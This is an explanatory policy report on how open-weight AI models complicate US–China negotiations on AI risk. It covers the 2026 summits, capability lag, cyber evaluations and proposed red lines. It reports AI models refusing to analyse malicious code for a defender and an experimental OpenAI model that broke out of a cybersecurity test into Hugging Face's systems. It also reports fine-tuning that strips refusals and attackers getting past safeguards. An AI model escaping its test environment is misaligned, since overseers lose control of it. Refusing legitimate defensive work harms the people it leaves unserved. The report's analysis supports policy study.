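# Open-weight AI models as an obstacle to US–China agreements on AI risk

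## What are open weights, and what are Washington and Beijing negotiating about AI?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. American and Chinese developers build most of the world's strongest models, and in 2026 the two governments began to negotiate about the risks. Open weights complicate those negotiations because nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. People disagree about how much, and some think open models make an agreement easier to reach.

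Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They start as random values. A program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of words, then saves the weights in a file. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable hard drive.

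Running a model means loading that file onto chips and pushing an input through it. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it and starts again. The developer plays no part in this. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so someone who could never have built such a model can still operate one. Meta reported using more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the big Llama, while a compressed version of it runs on a single server.

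Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small amount of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to follow its style of record-keeping, and someone else might do it to remove the model's refusals to discuss explosives. Either way, the result is a new file of weights that its maker can also publish.

Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers to a large number of questions. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025, using R1's outputs to train six smaller models built from weights that Alibaba and Meta had already published. Others do it without permission. Three major American developers have reported "distillation attacks", according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and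 International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the US government has accused China of conducting such attacks. So even if a developer guards its weights well, others can still copy some of its model's abilities.

### What a developer can do after launch

Users can access a closed model, such as the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic, only through its developer's service. The user sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The user never receives the weights, so the developer keeps powers that it would give up by publishing them.

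| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | Changes the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version | Publishes a corrected version, while old copies go on working |
| Monitor use | Can log requests and look for signs of abuse | Sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Suspend a user | Closes the account | Has no account to close |
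| Withdraw the model | Switches it off for everyone | Can delete its own download page, while existing copies remain |

In practice, the difference between open and closed weights is less sharp. Many people use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it instead of downloading it, and that company can monitor its customers and cut them off much as a closed developer can. But a customer who is cut off can look for another host, or buy hardware to run the model themselves. Developers often attach licenses that forbid certain uses, though a license mostly lets them sue violators they can identify. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, and their developer is then in the same position as one that published its weights.

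Politicians and journalists tend to call open-weight models "open source." Strictly speaking, open-source software includes what a programmer needs to rebuild it, and many open-weight models are released without their training data or training code. This difference doesn't affect whether a released model can be recalled, since the weights alone are enough to run it.

### Five things an agreement could limit

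"An agreement on AI risk" is a loose phrase, and the proposals that go under it ask for quite different things. An agreement could limit:

- Training. Compliance would mean that no developer in either country trains a model beyond an agreed limit, often an amount of computation.
- Model behavior. Compliance would mean that no AI system crosses an agreed red line, for instance by helping someone to build a biological weapon or by copying itself onto other machines without permission.
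- Release. Compliance would mean that developers keep back the weights of any model above an agreed level of capability or risk, the release threshold.
- Use. Compliance would mean that each state keeps a promise about what it will itself do with AI, whatever models it holds.
- Silence about incidents. Compliance would mean that a government which learns of a serious AI accident or attack tells the other one within an agreed time.

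Open weights affect some of these commitments more than others. A training limit applies before there are any weights to copy. A release threshold applies only at the moment of release, but a single breach is permanent. A red line on behavior is more demanding, because it has to hold for as long as anyone runs the model, including people who have fine-tuned it. Promises about use seem unaffected, because they concern a government's own conduct. Promises about incidents also concern a government's own conduct, but open weights partly undermine them. A government can pass on only what it hears about, and when someone misuses a downloaded copy at home, no developer is watching who might report it.

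### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

Washington and Beijing had discussed AI before the 2026 talks. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television feature on whether US–China relations over AI had reached a turning point, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after a 2023 summit in San Francisco. Officials first met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next event in the feature's chronology is in May 2026, and it lists no second session of the dialogue before then.

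In May 2026 President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The Chinese government afterwards announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The American government had issued no matching statement when CSIS published its commentary the following week. CSIS took Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home to suggest that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond cooperating on shared safety standards. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips had not come up. US media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was also a topic. If so, the presidents touched directly on the problem of open weights. The CSIS commentary does not mention that topic or record a signed agreement on AI. Neither does *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, in which specialists assess the summit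 for DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University.

In the forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed AI's place on the agenda partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable cybersecurity abilities. Chinese officials at first treated it as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. By Lee's account, they then began to worry that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics systems exposed. Paul Triolo, of the same institute, suggested that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses.

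Mythos is a closed model, and the worry Lee describes is that too few people can reach its capabilities. That is nearly the opposite of the worry about open weights. Two governments and a handful of companies could ease the first worry by agreeing to share access or warnings, but no comparable remedy exists for a model that everybody already has.

### The Washington texts

On September 20, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, reports in a single closing sentence that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent expected talks on AI risk to continue in Shenzhen in November, with runaway agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on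 their own and slip out of control) among the main concerns.

Xi arrived in Washington that week for a state visit. According to the Chinese readout of the September 24 White House meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. In Beijing's account, Trump agreed that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

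Each government then published its own account of the outcome. The American account is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both sides. Both accounts describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents, but they differ slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that the two sides agreed on establishing it and that the next exchange would occur "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

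The two governments did not even settle on a name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows how much the two governments' accounts of what they agreed can differ within a day.

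Press coverage was cautious. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs, though it quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level contacts as a way to make the relationship more durable. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the new channel. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in the CCTV News feature that, as far as he understood, the channel was already running, but this is not in either September text.

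On September 28, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### Shenzhen, and a session nobody has confirmed

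One of two previews of what the November dialogue might cover came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster. Its early October post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators and named three possible directions. The two sides could work out how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major" one. They could set rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and some consequence for failing to report. They could also place AI in a wider framework in which China takes full part and more countries are heard. The post was informed commentary, and neither government adopted it as an agenda.

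Bessent gave the other preview in a speech in New York on November 10, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. Pre-release testing was the closest any official came, in the remarks leading up to Shenzhen, to the question of which models developers should publish, but exchanging best practices would not commit anyone to withholding a model.

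Xi and Trump met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI risk, in which Xi called for closer coordination to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. The full Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". It contains nothing about open models or military decisions. The joint statement by the leaders of APEC's 21 economies does touch on open-source AI. Euronews' headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

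The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He treated this as separate from the technological competition, and in the same interview called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

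It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' hour together may have been all there was. The Chinese readout records no separate session of officials. On November 24, five days after the summit, the photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still gave the next round as due in November. Only the previews indicate what the session would cover. The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two presidents to meet for a fourth time. They will also face the expiry of a trade truce on January 10.

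Abiri's article argues that an incident channel starts to work only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Checks before release are valuable for a closed model, but its developer can still patch it or switch it off later. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that to copies people have already downloaded. Even a perfect rule, followed from the day of signing, would leave every earlier download in place. A promise between Washington and Beijing can bind the two governments, and perhaps through them the companies under their laws, but it would still have to cope with copies that neither government holds or can find.

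## What can an international limit still withhold once weights are public?

Anyone with the hardware to run the best open-weight model already has access to its capabilities, whatever Washington and Beijing later sign. That model sets the capability floor, and an international limit can still withhold capabilities above it. How much it can withhold depends on how far open models trail closed ones and on who can run the open models.

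### The arithmetic of the floor

Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at time t, and O(t) the capability of the best open-weight model. Suppose open models trail by a steady lag of L months. Then

O(t) = F(t − L)

so today's best open model matches the frontier as it stood L months ago. O(t) is the floor, and it depends on the best release from any developer anywhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on its own would leave the floor roughly where it is.

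Suppose the two governments agree on a cap at level C to keep capabilities of that level out of general reach. If C is at or below O(t), the cap withholds nothing from anyone who can run open models. If C is higher, the cap protects only the margin C − O(t), which shrinks as developers publish more weights. Closed models first reached every level between O(t) and F(t) within the last L months, so if releases continue at the same pace, open models will reach those levels within the next L months. A cap set at today's frontier, F(t), would therefore last L months.

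Nobody has built a model that reaches levels above F(t), so a training limit that every developer obeyed would keep those capabilities from everyone for as long as it held. Open models would rise to C and stop there, because no more capable model would exist for them to catch up with. Published weights therefore don't make a limit on future models pointless, though a developer outside the agreement could.

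The frontier's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a four-month lag between the frontier and open-weight models equals about 5 points, and a seven-month lag about 8. Each extra month by which an agreement delayed open releases would widen the gap by a little over one point. These figures are only illustrative, because the range of four to seven months is a British government estimate for cyber capabilities alone, while the index covers many kinds of task.

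The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and OpenAI released the closed GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. Epoch's table lists their scores as 151.6 and 159.4, respectively. A cap at 150 would have withheld nothing that week, because K2.6 had already passed it. A cap at 155 would have withheld the 3.4 points between K2.6 and the cap until an open model reached 155. Closed models had reached that score by February 5, so if open models trail by four to seven months, one would reach it between early June and early September.

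A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a lag in months, because progress comes in jumps and the scores are uncertain. The gap of nearly 8 points between those two models equals more than six months of average progress, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score only five months before Kimi's release. The error ranges of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro also overlap. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points.

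A real agreement would probably state C as an amount of training computation, which is only a rough guide to capability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is eleven times as many, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. On these estimates, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have blocked GPT-5 but allowed Kimi K2.5, an open model released five months later that is almost as capable.

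### How far behind are open models?

The range of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks. Some were within reach of a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest called for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

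The upper end of the range comes from a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall because it plans poorly, not because it hacks poorly. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It also warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps. It was unknown whether open developers could repeat those jumps as quickly.

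Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from about three months to ten. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released in December 2025 for overall ability and in February 2026 for cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the group's results, has newer figures from the autumn. Among unofficial estimates, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 separate benchmarks.

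| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb, June 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
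| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly, judged from photos | Open models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Nine public benchmarks | Open models generally | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | Open models generally | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

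Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the choice of test. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so open models look stronger on public benchmarks than on private ones. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to be two months behind. CAISI, which committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, estimated that it was eight months behind.

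The trend is also unclear. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities narrowed between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the overall lag widened slightly, from three months to four. Closed developers also hold models they haven't released, so the true lag may be longer than any of these figures, as Tech Jack Solutions noted in a summary of Epoch's work. A longer lag would mean the frontier is further ahead, but it wouldn't make open-weight models any less capable.

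A lag of a few months can correspond to a wide gap in ability. CAISI uses a method from school testing in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It estimates ability from the results of 35 models, then calculates a model's lag by finding when the frontier passed that model's level. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task.

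Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a single lag figure is of little use to negotiators. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the best American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well behind the best models at hacking. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on about 20. In the simulated corporate network, it got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders.

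In one of its ten runs, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That capability is now below the floor, no matter how far ahead the American models are. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do instead of how far they trail, because a good ranking makes people complacent and a bad one makes them defeatist. Negotiators likewise need to know which dangerous capabilities are already below O(t), because the lag matters only for the others.

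For those, the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have something similar without safeguards. An agreement that only lengthened the lag would therefore still be worth having.

### Why the floor rises after a release

A file of weights doesn't change by itself, but people learn to get more out of it. Some gains take almost no effort. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of its model of that name, reports that the model's score on a broad exam of expert knowledge rises from 43.5 to 56 percent when it can use tools. These gains are uneven. On one programming benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent software (the program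 that lets a model act in steps) and 67.3 with someone else's.

Giving a model a larger token budget can matter more, so a test score from launch day is best read as a minimum. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex retried the hacking tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the length of task it completed half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of a human expert's work. GPT-5.3 Codex is closed, but anyone who pays for the chips and electricity can give an open model a larger budget too. AISI also thinks its own results slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't tune its setup for them.

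Further training can make a publicly released model more capable. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from additional training, according to Z.ai's announcement as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the result worried Z.ai enough that it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Epoch later ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on cyber. Since GLM-5.2 was already public, others with enough skill, data and computing power could have attempted something similar. Few outsiders have all three, so for now most of these gains probably come from the original developers. But a limit that counted only the computation used to train a new base model would not cover further training.

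### Who can run Kimi K3?

People without the hardware can't reach the floor, and for the largest open models the obstacle is memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, mostly stored at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.13 terabytes in total, so Kimi K3 doesn't fit. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, estimates that the real requirement is nearer 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot keeps some of the weights at higher precision. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

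Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. It has 896 specialized parts, called experts, and uses 16 at a time in each layer that has them. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be loaded.

There are two ways around the problem. One is to use a newer server, since eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, hold 2.3 terabytes. The other is to compress the weights. By August 5, little more than a week after the date Moonshot had set for releasing them, a group called QuantTrio had compressed most of them to about 2.5 bits each. Its version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, takes up about 965 gigabytes and runs on a single server of eight H200s. QuantTrio confirmed that the model loads and writes text but published no test of how much ability was lost. The loss could be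 considerable, because more than half of the model's layers store their experts at 2 bits. At that setting, the compressed weights differ from the originals by about 45 percent on QuantTrio's measure of error, compared with about 4 percent at 4 bits.

Governments, large companies and many universities can afford an eight-chip server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Everyone else can rent the chips. Thunder Compute advertises chips able to run Moonshot's previous models, Kimi K2.6 and K2.7, from $1.09 an hour. If that is the price per chip, as is usual, eight cost about $9 an hour, which a small criminal group or a determined individual could afford. CAISI ran its own tests in much this way, downloading GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and loading it onto cloud servers. Running costs are also low. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised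 prices, one full attempt on the simulated corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

The capability available to people outside the leading labs depends on the hardware they can use. Someone with a cloud account and a little expertise is perhaps four to eight months behind the frontier. For someone who wants to run a model on a home computer, the best evidence is Epoch's finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of up to 14 points. The difference matters for an agreement because a cloud company knows who is paying for its chips, even if it doesn't know what the customer is running, whereas nobody sees a model running at home.

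### Does the floor ever fall?

AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". That is true of the copies themselves, but they can become harder to get, harder to run or less useful.

Downloading a model's weights depends on websites that host them. Hugging Face could delist a model, and few volunteers will keep a terabyte and a half online for years. QuantTrio says the cost of storage on Hugging Face is already becoming the main bottleneck for large models. Delisting would deter casual newcomers, but not anyone who already had a copy.

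The software needed to run a model can also become outdated. QuantTrio's version of Kimi K3, for example, needs a modified server program and particular versions of several other packages, which future chips may not support. This seems a weak barrier, since a careful owner can archive the software with the weights, and programmers can rewrite it for newer machines.

The better argument that a released model loses value to attackers over time is that its targets change. Each of the 41 Chrome flaws in Kimi K3's test comes with the fix that closed it, so an attack built on one of them is useless against an up-to-date browser. If a model's value to an attacker lay in knowing about particular flaws, that value would gradually disappear as people installed updates.

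Epoch's results from October 2026 count heavily against this. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing a single click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. It didn't need to know about the flaws in advance, because a fix shows where the flaw is. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could try the same thing in 2028 on a fix published that week. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which some organizations can't do quickly.

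How much open models help defenders is disputed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems closer to the truth about slow-moving institutions, given the Firefox evidence, but a company that updates its software within hours is in a much better position.

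Defenders also gain if their own models keep improving while the attacker's copy does not. At the recent rate, a model 8 points behind the frontier today would be 22 points behind in a year. A strict training limit would hold back everyone's new models, including the defenders'. Defenders could still use existing closed models to find and fix flaws, but their lead over the old open models would stop growing.

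Whether a harm fades depends mostly on whether anyone maintains the target. Attacks on regularly updated software, and on networks whose defenders have newer models, should become less effective. Old hospital equipment and factory controllers that nobody updates will stay exposed. People will stay exposed too, because a model that can write a convincing fraudulent email in ten languages, or help a government censor or monitor its citizens, will still be able to do so in five years.

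Biology may be the most lasting case, since software updates don't change how a pathogen affects the human body. There is little evidence on current open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. If a released model did give real help toward a biological weapon, that help would remain useful until governments built defenses such as vaccines or screening of synthetic DNA orders. Those defenses can take years to build, much longer than the lag, which is a matter of months.

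## Can red lines on AI behavior bind a model that anyone can modify?

Since 2024, Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed red lines for AI, such as a rule that no AI system may help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model has several ways to enforce such rules, but most of them are unavailable to a developer who has released the model's weights.

### Who has to obey?

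The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, Fu Ying. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

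- have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless a human has expressly agreed and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

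This list is worded as rules for the model, but a model can't sign an agreement or pay a fine, so the signatories made developers and governments responsible for compliance. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. Governments would register the largest models and training runs so that they could restrict the distribution of dangerous models. The statement doesn't mention open weights.

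Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for developers to prove to their own governments that the systems they build or deploy won't cross the Beijing lines. It said that models should be monitored after deployment as well as tested before it, and that automated checks should shut a model down if anyone operates it outside the conditions it was approved for. A developer can monitor a model and shut it down this way only if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

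By April 2026, when the group met in London, the signatories were treating open-weight models separately from closed ones. To prevent biological misuse of closed models, they recommended stronger refusals, identity checks and monitoring. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which they called "one of the few potential mitigations". They described current safeguards, particularly those of open-weight models, as "fragile and routinely bypassed". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

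The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent people, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, Washington and Beijing have agreed to keep talking about AI risk, but not on any list of red lines. The campaign's organizers distinguish red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article hosted by the OECD, explains the difference. A rule on use forbids people to use a system for an act it remains capable of, while a rule on behavior means that the system won't do it even when someone tells it to.

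| Rule | Origin | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can't copy itself without human approval | Beijing, 2024 | The model, by the wording; its developer, in practice |
| A developer proves to its government that a system won't cross a red line | Venice, 2024 | The developer |
| Models above a set level of hacking ability undergo tests, and wider release waits if necessary | London, 2026 | The developer and its government |
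| Nobody uses an AI system to pose as a human | Global Call, 2025 | Deployers and users |
| Nobody delegates the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system | Global Call, 2025 | The state |

Only the first of these depends on how a model behaves after release. The campaign's examples also include a "termination principle", which would forbid developing any AI system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. If "system" means a single running copy, an open-weight model can comply, because the person running it can usually switch it off. If it means every copy, all open-weight models break the rule as soon as they are released. Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, signed the call. Its signature doesn't necessarily conflict with those releases, because the organizers offer the examples as illustrations and don't ask signatories to endorse them.

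### Which safeguards come with the download?

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help with a weapon. The developer may have checked the person's identity before giving them access. A filter, a separate and usually smaller program, reads the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A second filter reads the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, close the account, and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

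Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights. Anyone who downloads the model gets them too, but can remove them with further training. Filters are separate software, which a developer can publish with the weights and recommend, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Identity checks, monitoring and withdrawal require requests to pass through the developer's computers, so they don't work when someone runs the model elsewhere.

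A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, which makes the model look safer than it is. Those filters are not included when someone downloads the weights. Anzen Research warned in its audit of Kimi K3 that some of the refusal scores reflected the hosting provider's behavior as well as the model's.

Safeguards on closed models aren't reliable either. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face. When Hugging Face asked commercial American models to analyze the attack, they refused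 to look at some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Closed weights didn't prevent the break-in, but they meant that one company could stop the model, retrain it and answer for what had happened.

### How open models behave in tests

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability also gives the most recent government evidence on safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either the browser attacks or the network break-in. The testers had to switch off the American closed models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do.

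The test shows that Kimi K3 had few safeguards against hacking requests even before anyone modified it, but not how easily someone can remove those safeguards. The testers gave no refusal rate and didn't cover biology. Refusing every hacking request wouldn't be ideal, because security staff write attacks on their own systems in order to fix them. But Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed reported, so no outer layer of safeguards can make up for what the model itself permits.

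Kimi K3 is not unusual. One DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams, according to an article in Just Security. Modified models are even more permissive. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark of closed and open models. It found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in open-weight models that outsiders had altered to remove their refusals, according to a July article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's counterterrorism center.

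### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after testing how dangerous it could be made. Other developers had mostly reported how often the released versions of their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker will fine-tune the model.

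Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The released model had scored zero on one set of biology questions that required long written answers, because it wouldn't answer them. After further training, it did better than human experts. A regulator who saw only the first score could not have judged how much the model knew.

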